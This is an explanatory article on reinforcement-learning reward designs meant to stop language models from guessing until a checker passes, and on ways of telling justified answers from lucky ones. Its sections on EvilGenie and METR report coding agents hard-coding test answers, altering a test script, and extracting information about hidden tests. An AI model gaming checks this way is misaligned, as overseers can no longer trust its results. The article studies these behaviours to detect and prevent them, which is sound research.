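# Training rewards that limit retries or pay for calibrated confidence: do they stop models from guessing and checking?

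## What is guess-and-check, and which training designs are meant to stop it?

Guess-and-check means proposing answers with little reason to think they are right, then using a checker to find one that passes. For example, someone who has forgotten the code to a three-digit padlock can try combinations until it opens, but they learn nothing that would help them open another padlock.

Language models can acquire the same habit when training rewards them for getting an answer past an automatic checker. This works well enough while the checker is available. But people also ask these models to draft legal memos or write code that has no tests, and there the ability to search until something passes is of little use.

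Researchers have tried four changes to the training reward that could discourage guess-and-check. They limit how often the model may submit an answer, penalize it for running tests or using other tools, grade it with tests it never sees, or score the confidence it states with its answer. All four modify the same basic training method.

### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

A model can learn a task by copying worked solutions, but good ones are expensive, and for many tasks checking an answer is much easier than demonstrating how to reach it. For example, a maths answer can be compared with the known result, and a code patch can be run against tests. Trainers can therefore let the model find its own approach, check the result, and reinforce the approaches that lead to good results. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of practical lessons from this kind of training, starts from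 this idea.

This is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training open language models, introduced the name. The model being trained is called the policy because it can be seen as a rule that gives the probability of each action in a situation. The policy writes several answers to a question, a fixed program grades each one, and training updates the model's weights to make the rewarded answers more likely. *Tulu 3* also subtracts a penalty when the policy drifts too far from the starting model.

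*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) shows how well the recipe can work with very little supervision. DeepSeek rewarded its R1-Zero model for a correct final answer and for putting its reasoning and answer in the right format, but placed no constraint on how it reasoned. The company avoided using neural networks as judges for these tasks because it had seen models learn to exploit them. During training, the model's average first-try accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

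DeepSeek's update rule, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), comes from the company's earlier report *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each question, the policy produces a group of answers. GRPO takes each answer's reward, subtracts the group's average, and divides by the group's standard deviation. For example, if a group has sixteen answers (the number DeepSeek used for R1-Zero) and four are right, with a reward of 1 for right and 0 for wrong, the average is 0.25. Each right answer then gets about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all sixteen are right, or all are wrong, every answer's result is zero and the policy learns nothing from that question.

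In the basic version, every token (a word or a piece of one) in an answer receives the answer's score. Training therefore reinforces a useful step and a pointless one equally if they occur in the same successful attempt.

### Own checks, oracles and graders

Three kinds of checking can happen around a training episode, and it's easy to confuse them because programmers call all of them tests.

The policy can make its own checks. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, describe good examples from a coding model they trained at the data company Surge AI. In one task, the model had to write a program to decompress Zstandard files on a machine with no existing Zstandard program to compare against. It first wrote a compressor, compressed some data of its own, and checked that its decompressor recovered the original, so nobody had to supply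 the right answer.

Own checks can also be bad. On a task that required solving equations in two dimensions, the model as it was before this training assumed that one dimension would do. It wrote its solver on that basis, and then tested the solver on data that it had made with the same assumption built in. That check could never have exposed the mistake. (Surge AI was testing its own training data here, and the researchers picked their cases from tasks that only the trained model solved, so the examples illustrate what a good check looks like and are no guide to how often models make one.)

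An oracle is a checker outside the policy that reports during the episode whether the policy's answer is right. Its feedback can be as little as a request to try again after each wrong answer, as in *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-turn LLM Reasoning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), where the episode ends when the model answers correctly. It can also be more detailed, such as a list of passed and failed tests.

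Not all feedback from the environment is oracle feedback, though. *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (2026) separates the two in one experimental condition, where the agent loses access to success labels, scores and detailed checks of whether it has completed the task, but still sees the results of its actions, including error messages. A program that runs without an error may still compute the wrong thing, and the agent has to work that out for itself.

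The grader sets the reward at the end. The policy need never be shown the grader's verdict, which can affect it through the weight update alone. One program can be both grader and oracle. In Liu and colleagues' setup, the answer key that triggers "try again" also determines the reward.

When people use the model, the grader is gone, and an oracle is available only if the user has a test suite or an answer key. The model's own checks are the only ones always available, so training that leaves them undeveloped does harm that the training reward doesn't measure.

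### One coding episode

In a small made-up task, a function should divide a bill, in cents, among several people, with any leftover cents going one each to the people at the top of the list. The existing code rounds each share down, so dividing 100 cents among three people gives 33 each and leaves one cent unassigned. The policy gets two tests, which check that the function returns 34, 33 and 33 for 100 cents among three people, and 30 each for 90 cents among three. The policy may edit the code and run the tests any number of times. It receives a reward of 1 if both tests pass at the end and 0 otherwise.

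One way for the policy to earn the reward of 1 is to read the code, see that the division leaves a remainder, and change the code to hand out that remainder one cent at a time from the top of the list. It then runs the tests once to confirm the fix.

Another way is to try edits until the tests pass. Rounding up gives 34, 34, 34, which fails. Rounding to the nearest cent gives 33 each again. Giving an extra cent to the last person puts it in the wrong place. Giving it to the first person fixes one test but breaks the other, because 90 cents now becomes 31, 30, 30. On the tenth attempt, the policy gives the first person an extra cent only when the bill doesn't divide evenly. Both tests pass, and the policy gets a reward of 1.

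The tenth edit is wrong. When 101 cents are split three ways, it returns 34, 33 and 33, which loses a cent again because the remainder is two and only one person pays extra. Even if the edit had been correct, the policy would still have reached it by guessing, and the reward would still be the same as for a fix based on understanding the bug. *SWE-RM* (2025), a paper on feedback for coding agents, points out that rewards from running tests cannot distinguish between two attempts that end in the same result.

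GRPO makes this slightly worse. If the ten-edit episode scores above its group's average, the update reinforces the nine failed edits as strongly as the tenth. (Good habits ride along in the same way: a careful test that the policy writes before a correct fix also gets credit.)

A reward for passing tests can favor guessing over working out the fix. Suppose a blind edit has a 20% chance of passing and the tries are independent. A policy that guesses ten times then has an 89% chance of at least one pass. A second policy works out the fix from the code, submits it without retrying, and is right 80% of the time, so it earns less reward on average than the guesser. Without the tests, each policy would have to submit its first attempt, and the guesser would be right at most 20% of the time, while the second policy would still be right 80% of the time.

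Real tries aren't independent, and a policy can both understand the code and retry when it makes a mistake. But when retries already get nearly all the reward, understanding the code adds almost nothing to it. Liu and colleagues warn that right-or-wrong rewards can induce "blind trial-and-error or repeated guesses", but they offer this as a reason for their reward design and didn't measure it.

Gehring, Zheng and colleagues (2024) report relevant measurements in *RLEF*. They trained two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 model on competitive programming problems, allowing up to three attempts per problem and showing the model some public test results after each failed attempt. They then compared three answers given in sequence with feedback to three given independently without it.

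| Model | With feedback, before → after training | Without feedback, before → after training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.5% → 16.0% | 11.8% → 9.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 27.4% → 40.1% | 26.2% → 30.3% |

The small model got better with the oracle and worse without it. The large model improved in both cases, but three times as much with the oracle. Both models date from 2024 and are far weaker than current ones, so the results show only that training can make a model dependent on its oracle, but doesn't always.

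Gehring and colleagues also replaced the real test results with results from an unrelated problem. The trained models then became much worse at repairing their code, which is decent evidence that they had been using the feedback. Yet the chance that at least one of ten runs would succeed fell only slightly. The researchers attribute this to the models falling back on a series of varied programs, any of which might be correct. Each run still stopped as soon as a program passed the public tests, so with useless feedback the process was close to pure guess-and-check.

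### The four designs

Some researchers designed these rewards to make agents cheaper or training faster, rather than to stop guessing. But each design removes one of the conditions that let the ten-edit episode earn reward.

**Limiting submissions.** A submission is an answer handed in for reward. Under a single-submission reward, the policy can submit only once, and a wrong answer ends the episode with no reward. Liu and colleagues use a softer version, in which a correct answer earns less the later it comes. Both designs apply only to submitted answers, not to any trials the policy can run privately before submitting.

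Some designs let the model try as often as it likes but **penalize test runs or tool calls**, either all of them or only those above an allowance. Some of these runs are wasteful. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) describes agents that rerun the same tests after a clear result, without having changed the patch. *CARE-PO* (2026) penalizes each call, with special attention to repeated calls and calls that add nothing new. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) penalizes only calls beyond a budget that grows with the task, because complex tasks need some exploration. A flat penalty per test run also applies to useful tests, such as the one that confirmed the good fix in the bill-splitting example.

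**Hiding the deciding tests.** The policy can search until the visible tests pass, but the reward depends on hidden tests that it can neither read nor run. The tenth edit would have failed a hidden test with 101 cents. Gehring and colleagues split their tests this way, partly so that the model couldn't copy expected outputs from the feedback into its next answer. Mehta and colleagues show their model a detailed specification but hide the tests of the requested behaviour, so the model has to decide what to check.

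**Scoring stated confidence.** Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that an ordinary correctness reward gives the same score to a lucky guess as to a well-founded answer, and the same score to a wrong answer as to an admission of not knowing. Their model states its confidence with each answer, and the reward depends on both. A wrong answer scores lower if the model was confident in it. The model can still guess, but a guess gets the most reward when the model says it is guessing.

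None of these rewards directly measures whether the policy had good reasons. They are computed from submissions, calls, hidden test results and stated numbers, in the hope that having good reasons is the easiest way to score well. But a policy with one submission can still try twenty candidates in its private reasoning. DeepSeek reports that R1-Zero's reasoning grew longer during training and came to include trying out alternatives. Such reasoning might be a careful derivation with some dead ends, or it might be uncounted search, the same ten blind edits made where the reward neither limits nor penalizes them. For each design, the question is whether the trained model gives justified answers, ones backed by a derivation or by checks that would support them even if no oracle existed, or keeps guessing where the reward doesn't count it.

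## How can one tell a justified answer from a lucky one?

Trial and error can be a legitimate way to find an answer. Suppose a student needs a number that satisfies x³ + x = 30. They try 2 and get 10, then try 3 and get 30. They can now show that 3 is right without anyone marking it. A student who instead calls out "2?" and then "3?" to a teacher holding the answer key reaches the same answer but can't say why it is right.

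The student who put 3 into the equation has a justified answer, however they came to think of 3, because the substitution would support it even without an oracle. Similarly, a language model can try twenty candidates in its private reasoning and still give a justified answer, as long as it has a sound way of its own to reject the bad ones.

An answer can have more or less support. Substitution shows that 3 solves the equation, but not that it is the only solution. Showing that takes one more step, which is to note that x³ + x always grows as x grows, so it can equal 30 only once. A check provides little support if a wrong answer would also have passed it, as happened when Surge AI's model tested a solver on data that contained the same mistaken assumption as the solver.

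Whether an answer is correct doesn't show whether it was justified, since a guess can be right and a programmer's well-chosen tests can miss a rare case. Researchers therefore have to look for indirect signs of justification, and with each method they mistake some lucky answers for justified ones.

### Regrading with a stronger checker

One way is to run more tests on the programs that passed the first set. The drop in the pass rate shows how many merely fitted those first tests.

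Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) tried this in *EvilGenie*, giving coding agents 154 hard programming-contest problems. For each problem, the agent got a folder with the problem, a solution file to fill in, a test script and most of the tests. They held back a random 30% of the tests, up to ten per problem, without telling the agent. The agent could read, edit and run everything in the folder, so it could cheat by copying the expected outputs into its program or rewriting the tests.

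Nine problems were ambiguous, because their tests rejected some valid answers or contradicted the problem statement. The other 145 gave these results:

| Agent | Legitimate and correct | Hard-coded test answers | Heuristic solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-5) | 77.2% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Claude Code (Claude Sonnet 4) | 42.1% | 2.1% | 20.7% |
| Gemini CLI (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 58.6% | 0% | 0% |

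Gemini CLI also altered the test script once. Hard-coding was much more common on the nine ambiguous problems, where honest work often couldn't pass. Codex did it on four, Claude Code on three and Gemini CLI on two. These agents date from 2025. In a separate setup, Gabor and colleagues ran newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They saw no significant overall trend in reward hacking (exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task), although the rate fell over time among Anthropic's reasoning models.

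Heuristic solutions, which work on many inputs without solving the problem in general, are the closest thing here to guess-and-check. For instance, a program might search small cases fully and always answer 0 for large ones. Gabor and colleagues suggest that Claude Code cheated more than Gemini because it made many quick edits, each followed by a reminder that the tests were failing, while Gemini often thought for a long time before writing anything. They didn't test this explanation.

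The held-out tests were a mediocre detector. Across all three agents, 14 programs passed the visible tests but failed a held-out one, but four of these were honest attempts that were too slow or failed on an edge case. The held-out tests also missed three of the six heuristic solutions by Claude Code that passed the visible tests on the unambiguous problems.

Gabor and colleagues got better results by having another language model judge the code. They gave GPT-5 the problem and the final program, and on unambiguous problems it raised one false alarm and missed no known case. Adding the held-out tests improved the results very little. But only 12 of the 308 Codex and Claude Code submissions used to compare judges were true cases, and the researchers only spot-checked programs that no method had flagged, so they could easily have overlooked cases the judge missed.

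The comparison also slightly understates what regrading can do. The held-out tests were drawn at random from the same pool as the visible ones, so they tended to miss the same errors. More tests make a checker stronger only if they cover new kinds of input.

Even a perfect checker would pass a correct program that the agent had found by guessing, so regrading is more informative about a policy than about a single answer. If a policy often guesses until weak tests pass, many of its passing programs will be wrong, and over a large set of problems a good second checker will pass fewer of them than the weak tests did. If the second checker passes them all, the policy's answers are right, but it may still have needed the oracle to find them.

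### Taking the oracle away

Researchers can test that dependence by removing the feedback and measuring how far accuracy falls. The hypothetical guesser from earlier would lose most of its score, while the policy that works out the fix would lose nothing.

A real drop in performance when feedback is removed is harder to interpret, because feedback often contains useful information. A programmer who fixes the cause of an error after reading the error message isn't guessing, but would also do worse without the message.

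Accuracy without test feedback should be compared before and after training, because the size of the drop when feedback is removed can mislead. When Gehring and colleagues trained their larger Llama model, the gap between its scores with and without feedback grew from 1.2 to 9.8 percentage points. This could be mistaken for growing dependence on feedback, although the model had also improved without it. The smaller model had got worse without feedback.

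Without an oracle, a model can still review its own work, but that may not help. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) cites 2024 research in which language models struggled to correct their reasoning without outside feedback and often made their answers worse by trying. Those models were much older, so the finding may not apply to current ones.

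Users probably care most about accuracy without the oracle, but it doesn't show whether a particular answer is justified. A model can get a problem right on the first try by luck or by recognizing a familiar pattern.

### Comparing stated confidence with outcomes

If a policy has good grounds for some answers and is guessing at others, its confidence should be able to distinguish the two. Researchers can prompt it for the probability that each answer is right and compare the probabilities with the results. They mostly use three measures for this comparison.

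**Expected calibration error (ECE)** measures whether stated confidence matches the share of right answers. The researcher sorts answers into bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width. In each bin, they take the difference between the average confidence and the share of right answers, ignoring its sign. They then average these differences, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it:

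ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |share right in bin − average confidence in bin|

The **Brier score** is the average of (c − y)², where c is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and 0 is perfect. Trainers can also build a reward from this score, but here it only measures the result.

**AUROC** (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Confidence unrelated to correctness gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

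A policy can be perfectly calibrated even when its stated confidence does not distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. Suppose a policy answers 100 problems, gets 30 right, and states a confidence of 0.3 every time. Its calibration error is 0, because all its answers fall in one bin, where the average confidence and the share right are both 0.3. Its Brier score is 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21. Its AUROC is 0.5, because every comparison between a right and a wrong answer is a tie.

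Two other made-up policies, also with 30 right answers out of 100, show how the measures come apart:

| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 on every answer | 0 | 0.21 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 on 40 answers (24 right), 0.1 on 60 answers (6 right) | 0 | 0.15 | 0.79 |
| 0.99 on every right answer, 0.98 on every wrong one | 0.68 | 0.67 | 1 |

The policy in the bottom row perfectly separates its right answers from its wrong ones, but anyone who took its numbers at face value would trust every answer. Both kinds of failure affect the Brier score, but a single score doesn't show which one occurred.

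In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) report a case nearly identical to the constant 0.3. They averaged the probabilities that a small DeepSeek coding model had assigned to the tokens it wrote, and fitted a simple formula to turn that average into a confidence. The model solved 35.6% of the Python tasks. The resulting confidence had a calibration error of 0.002, but its AUROC was 0.520, close to the 0.5 expected from chance. Its Brier score was 0.230, and stating 0.356 every time would have scored a slightly better 0.229.

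Modern coding agents do worse than this when they simply state their chance of success as a number. Kaddour and colleagues had three models attempt 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of substantial changes to real software projects. For each attempt, they asked a fresh agent built on the same model to estimate the chance of success. It saw the task and the code before the attempt, the work so far at 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps, and the finished patch afterwards.

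| Model | Actual success | Average estimate afterwards | AUROC before / after | Brier score afterwards | Brier score for always stating the actual success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 / 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 / 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.17 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 / 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.20 |

Seeing the finished patch didn't make the agents' estimates more informative. If anything, they told correct patches from incorrect ones better before the work began, although the differences are within the margin of error. In one case, an agent gave a planned change a 45% chance of success because it would have to know the exact name of a browser setting. The reviewing agent, which saw a plausible-looking patch, raised the estimate to 82%, but the patch was wrong.

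Agents' confidence often fell as they worked, a pattern Kaddour and colleagues call "cold feet". It fell during 71% of GPT's attempts and 97% of Claude's, by about the same amount whether the attempt succeeded or failed, so an agent can become more doubtful without having a better idea of what is wrong.

The researchers also asked agents to look for bugs before giving an estimate. This reduced GPT's calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30, but it lowered confidence almost equally on good and bad patches, and AUROC fell from 0.58 to 0.55. Rescaling the ordinary estimates reduced the calibration error to 0.01. For Claude and Gemini, confidence fell more on the bad patches, which suggests that the search found real bugs, but with only 100 tasks the evidence is weak.

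A more important limit is that the estimating agents could read files but couldn't run code, because the researchers didn't want them to see test results. This ruled out checks like the compress-and-decompress test from the previous section. The results show that these models were poor at judging code by reading it, but not how well an agent could judge work it had tested itself.

### Recognizing a hard problem or a bad attempt

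A high AUROC may only show that confidence tracks the difficulty of the questions, rather than the quality of the answers. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two coding tasks that one agent attempted ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. A predictor that never looks at an attempt could give every attempt at the easy task a 90% chance of success and every attempt at the hard task 10%. Its AUROC over all twenty attempts would be 0.9, but within either task it would be 0.5, because every attempt at the same task gets the same number.

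With hundreds of tasks, AUROC almost entirely reflects differences between tasks. In two of the collections that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues studied, more than 99.9% of the comparisons behind AUROC were between different tasks. On one large collection, a predictor that used only each task's failure rate reached 0.945 overall but 0.5 within a task, which is no better than chance. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) reports a smaller gap for a signal computed from the model's token scores, which reached 0.801 between different questions and 0.583 between answers to the same question.

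A sense of difficulty is useful for deciding which questions a model should decline, but it can't distinguish a justified answer from a lucky answer to the same question.

The same problem affects attempts to predict from a model's internal states whether its answer will be right. These states are long lists of numbers that the model computes as it writes, and a small classifier trained to make the prediction is called a probe. Mammen and colleagues trained probes on three small open coding models doing Bash, SQL and Python tasks. Their main probe read the states at the end of each action and reached an AUROC between 0.65 and 0.84. In all nine combinations of model and task type, one of their two internal methods beat every method based on output probabilities.

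But they compared single attempts at different tasks, so a probe could have scored well just by recognizing which tasks were hard. In *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, Bulut (2026) rebuilt a published type of probe that reads the first few tokens of a model's reasoning. It scored 0.849 over all problems, but only 0.496, no better than chance, among attempts at the same problem.

Some probes can't be using the attempt, because they predict success before the model has written a word. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) made such predictions from internal states, with an AUROC above 0.7 for several models. For one model, the AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64 when they let the model reason for longer, even though the model's accuracy rose. A more flexible probe recovered most of the loss, so most of the information was still there.

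There does seem to be some information about individual attempts. In one of the collections studied by Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues, the within-task score for predictions from the agent's visible behavior rose from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten, and failures were easier to predict for weaker models. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) also reports a signal that holds when comparing two answers to the same question. But researchers train success probes on right and wrong answers, so a lucky success and a justified one carry the same label, and even a perfect probe would only predict whether an answer is right.

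### Reading the trajectories

The remaining option is to read the trajectory (the record of what the model wrote and did) and look for the grounds for its answer. A reader can see whether the model found a fix by diagnosing the problem or by trying another edit after nine had failed. EvilGenie's judge couldn't do this because it received only the final program.

People can't read every trajectory from a training run, so researchers use other models as judges. Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026), in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, tested such judges on 517 coding trajectories, just over half of them containing a reward hack. Claude Opus 4.5 had generated the trajectories, with instructions to keep the hacks subtle, and software engineers had checked them. The best judge, GPT-5.2, scored 45% when it saw one trajectory at a time and 63% when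 it could compare several. (The score is an average F1, which penalizes both missed hacks and false alarms.)

This is much worse than the nearly perfect results in EvilGenie, but the tasks differ a lot. A contest solution is one short file, so a hard-coded answer is easy to spot. The trajectories in the newer test had about 26 messages each and covered 54 kinds of hack. Judges had the most trouble when noticing a hack required understanding the purpose of the work, but the human readers didn't have this problem. Judging whether a model had good reasons for an answer requires the same kind of understanding.

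Telling a justified answer from a lucky one may also be harder than spotting a hack. A model that makes ten blind edits and runs the permitted tests after each one has broken no rule, so a judge that looks for cheating should not flag it. Neither EvilGenie nor the newer benchmark labels answers as justified or lucky, so the judges' scores on them don't show how well a judge would distinguish the two.

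Readers who find cheating still have to decide how to count it. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, faced this choice in June with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is the time people would need for tasks the model completes half the time, not how long the model can keep running. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate of detected cheating of any public model METR had tested in the same setup. In some tasks, it used intermediate submissions to extract information about the hidden tests. In another, it obtained hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer.

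| How METR counts cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR doesn't regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure assumes the model couldn't do the task honestly, which may be false. If cheating counts as success, the exploit is treated as the skill the task was meant to test. Leaving those attempts out removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. To learn what the model could have done honestly, METR would have to close the loopholes and run those tasks again.

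## What does a model learn when only one submission counts, or each retry pays less?

Limiting submissions is the simplest of the four designs, and a little algebra shows how strongly it favours solving a problem over guessing.

Suppose each answer a policy submits is right with probability p, regardless of its earlier answers, and a right answer earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode. If the policy can submit up to K times without penalty, it gets no reward only when all K answers are wrong, so its average reward is 1 − (1 − p)^K. If only one submission counts, its average reward is p.

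Discounting the reward for each retry is a middle option between counting only the first submission and rewarding every retry in full. A correct first submission earns a reward of a, a correct second earns a², a correct third earns a³ and so on, where a is a number between 0 and 1. If each try succeeds with probability p, the policy first succeeds on try k with probability (1 − p)^(k−1) × p, for a reward of a^k. Multiplying these and summing over every k gives an average reward of ap ÷ (1 − a(1 − p)).

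Here is what these rewards pay a guesser who is right 30% of the time and a careful solver who is right 70% of the time:

| Reward | Guesser (p = 0.3) | Solver (p = 0.7) | Gain from solving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited free tries | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Five free tries | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.17 |
| Unlimited tries, a = 0.8 | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.19 |
| One submission | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.40 |

Every reward except unlimited tries without penalty favours solving, but perhaps not by enough. If the trainer also penalizes long answers, and careful reasoning incurs an average penalty of 0.25, then solving is worthwhile only when a single submission counts.

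A trainer can adjust the discount a between two extremes: retries barely reduce the reward as a approaches 1, and only the first submission matters as it approaches 0. But a discount never makes it worthwhile to give up. With a = 0.8, a right answer on the tenth try still earns about 0.11, and another wrong answer carries no penalty.

The formulas depend on p, not on how the policy reached its answer, so they reward good reasoning only where it makes the answer more likely to be right. A policy that derives its answers and one that recognizes familiar problems earn the same reward if both are right 70% of the time. If a rule of thumb is right 70% of the time and a long derivation only 65%, because of slips along the way, the rule of thumb earns more on average even when only one submission counts.

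### Training with retries, testing without them

In several experiments, models that could retry during training gave better single answers afterwards. The algebra makes the single submission look best, but it compares only existing policies, and a reward must also help a policy learn.

*WebSeer* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model to answer questions using tools for searching the web, reading pages and running code. During training, each time the model submitted an answer, it got back a score from 0 to 1 for how closely the words matched the right answer. If the score was too low, the model could keep searching and submit again. The reward was the score, multiplied by a discount factor once per submission, minus a penalty for very long output.

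They also trained a version that could submit only once. In the tests, both versions had to give a single answer:

| Submissions allowed in training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA tool calls | SimpleQA accuracy | SimpleQA tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several, with a discount | 70.9% | 7.9 | 78.9% | 8.6 |
| One | 67.3% | 7.4 | 76.0% | 6.2 |

The model trained with a single submission did worse than the one trained with retries at answering in one submission. The gaps were about 19 and 15 questions, in tests of 512 questions each, so chance could explain either gap. The model trained with retries also used more tools before answering, especially on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions.

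An example in the paper shows what extra checking can add. The question was which hand each of the first five picks in the 1998 baseball draft batted with. An untrained model, Qwen2.5-14B, read that Mark Mulder was a left-handed pitcher and concluded that he batted left-handed too. WebSeer opened his page and looked up his batting hand. Both models said "left", which is right, but only WebSeer had a good reason. (The discount may not deserve the credit, because He and colleagues had first fine-tuned WebSeer on examples of models catching and correcting their own mistakes.)

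Chung, Du and Fu (2025), in *Learning from Failures in Multi-Attempt Reinforcement Learning*, gave a right answer the same reward whichever try it came on. For each maths question, they allowed a random number of tries from one to five and told their small model how many it had left. This setup still favours solving, because one question in five allows only a single try. The guesser in the table above would succeed on 61% of questions and the solver on 91%.

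With one try, their model averaged 45.6% over five benchmarks, compared with 42.3% for a model trained with single answers. When both models could try again after a wrong answer, they scored 52.5% and 43.2%.

The evidence for an advantage on the first try is weak. In a breakdown by benchmark, the model trained with retries was ahead by two problems on one small competition set and four on another. It tied on a third benchmark and was behind on the other two, which are much larger. The gain from a second try is more convincing, but it depends on an oracle to identify wrong first answers.

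The paper's own example of a correction looks a lot like guess-and-check. The model had to find the c for which x(3x + 1) < c exactly when x is between −7/3 and 2. Its first attempt ended with two candidates, 140/3 and 14, and it submitted the larger. After hearing that this was wrong, it submitted 14, which is right. Yet putting either end of the interval into x(3x + 1) gives 14, so the model could have settled the matter itself the first time. (The printed dialogue omits some steps, so it may have done this before the second answer.)

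*ReAPO* (Dao, Morton-Ferguson and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that retries can improve first answers. Its method tries to minimize the expected number of failed attempts before a right answer, so every failure counts against the policy even if it succeeds later. If each attempt has the same chance p of being right, the expected number of failures is 1/p − 1, which is 2.3 for the guesser and 0.4 for the solver.

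The ReAPO experiments mostly allowed one retry and gave each attempt its own credit. Suppose a group has four episodes, of which two are right on the first try, one is wrong and then right, and one is wrong twice. If GRPO scores whole episodes, it counts three successes and one failure, and every answer in a successful episode gets about +0.6, including the wrong first answer in the third. ReAPO instead pools all six answers and gives each of the three right ones +1 and each of the three wrong ones −1. In the bill-splitting example, the nine failed edits would no longer share the credit for the tenth.

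Dao and colleagues tested only first answers, without feedback, on seven maths and science benchmarks. They compared ReAPO with ordinary GRPO, which here rewards a single answer per episode:

| Model | Before training | Single answers in training | ReAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 14.1% | 21.1% | 22.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 19.0% | 28.8% | 31.0% |

The gains are modest, but the researchers repeated the training with several random seeds. They also tested whether the gains came from retries producing more text to learn from. On a still smaller model, they gave ordinary GRPO twice as many training steps in one version and twice as many answers per question in another. Neither version matched ReAPO. Giving each episode one shared score also did worse, so how ReAPO assigns credit seems to matter too.

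SCoRe, a 2024 method, always asks for a second answer, without an oracle to tell the model whether the first was right. This is closer to how people use models, but Chung and colleagues point out that a model trained this way has a strong incentive to repeat its first answer. Dao and colleagues found that SCoRe's second answers were less accurate on average than ReAPO's first answers, but the team ran only the second of SCoRe's two training stages, so this wasn't a full test.

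### Improving the first try or the rescue

Training with retries can improve a model's first answer or its ability to recover from a bad one. *Learning to Correct* (Ildiz, Gozeten and colleagues, 2026) works out which of these a reward encourages when it counts success within K tries and doesn't penalize retries.

Suppose a model gets two tries and is rewarded if either is right. Let p₁ be the chance that the first is right and p₂ the chance that the second is right after the first has failed. The chance of success is then p₁ + (1 − p₁)p₂, so an increase in p₁ raises it by only 1 − p₂ times as much. For example, if the second try succeeds after 90% of failures, making the first try right 10 percentage points more often adds only one percentage point to the chance of success. A policy that is good at correcting failed first tries therefore gains little reward from better first answers.

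The method that Ildiz and colleagues propose follows this logic exactly, multiplying each attempt's credit by the estimated chance that all later attempts would fail. They call it "calibrated" because it corrects a simpler method that scores each attempt separately, without the multiplier. That simpler method in effect discounts later tries. The term "calibrated" here has nothing to do with stated confidence.

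Ildiz and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on competition maths and text mazes, with two tries per problem. The simpler method produced more right first answers and used fewer tries, while the calibrated method improved second tries and solved more problems overall. They treat the simpler method's preference for early success as a bias, but someone trying to discourage guess-and-check would want that bias. However, on an artificial path-finding task, a model trained with the simpler method learned more slowly than one given a single score for the whole episode.

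A variant of that task shows why forbidding retries can be a mistake. The policy had to reach a goal while avoiding a trap that was equally likely to be in either of two places, and it couldn't know which. With a single submission, it could succeed only half the time. With two tries, choosing at random each time raises the success rate to 75%, and training stalled at about that level. To do better, the policy has to remember where the first try failed and choose the other place. This is a legitimate use of trial and error, because the failure supplies information that the policy couldn't get by reasoning.

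### When almost every first try fails

Retries matter most at the start of training on a hard task, when a right-or-wrong reward gives a sparse signal. Every attempt in a GRPO group often fails, which leaves the policy nothing to learn from. If a policy is right 1% of the time and gets one submission per episode, 92% of groups of eight will contain no success. Allowing only one submission would reward better reasoning, but the policy would rarely get that reward.

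*Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) deals with a severe case, training models to write programs along with proofs that the programs are correct. A program verifier checks each proof against a specification, a formal statement of what the program must do. For the bill-splitting function, the specification could require that the shares add up to the bill and that no two differ by more than a cent. A proof has to cover every possible bill, so the edit that loses a cent on 101 would fail, although it passed the two weak tests.

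The verifier usually needs hints in the code, such as a note that the cents handed out so far never exceed the bill. In one task, the model received a correct program and had to write only these hints. In the other, it had to write the program as well.

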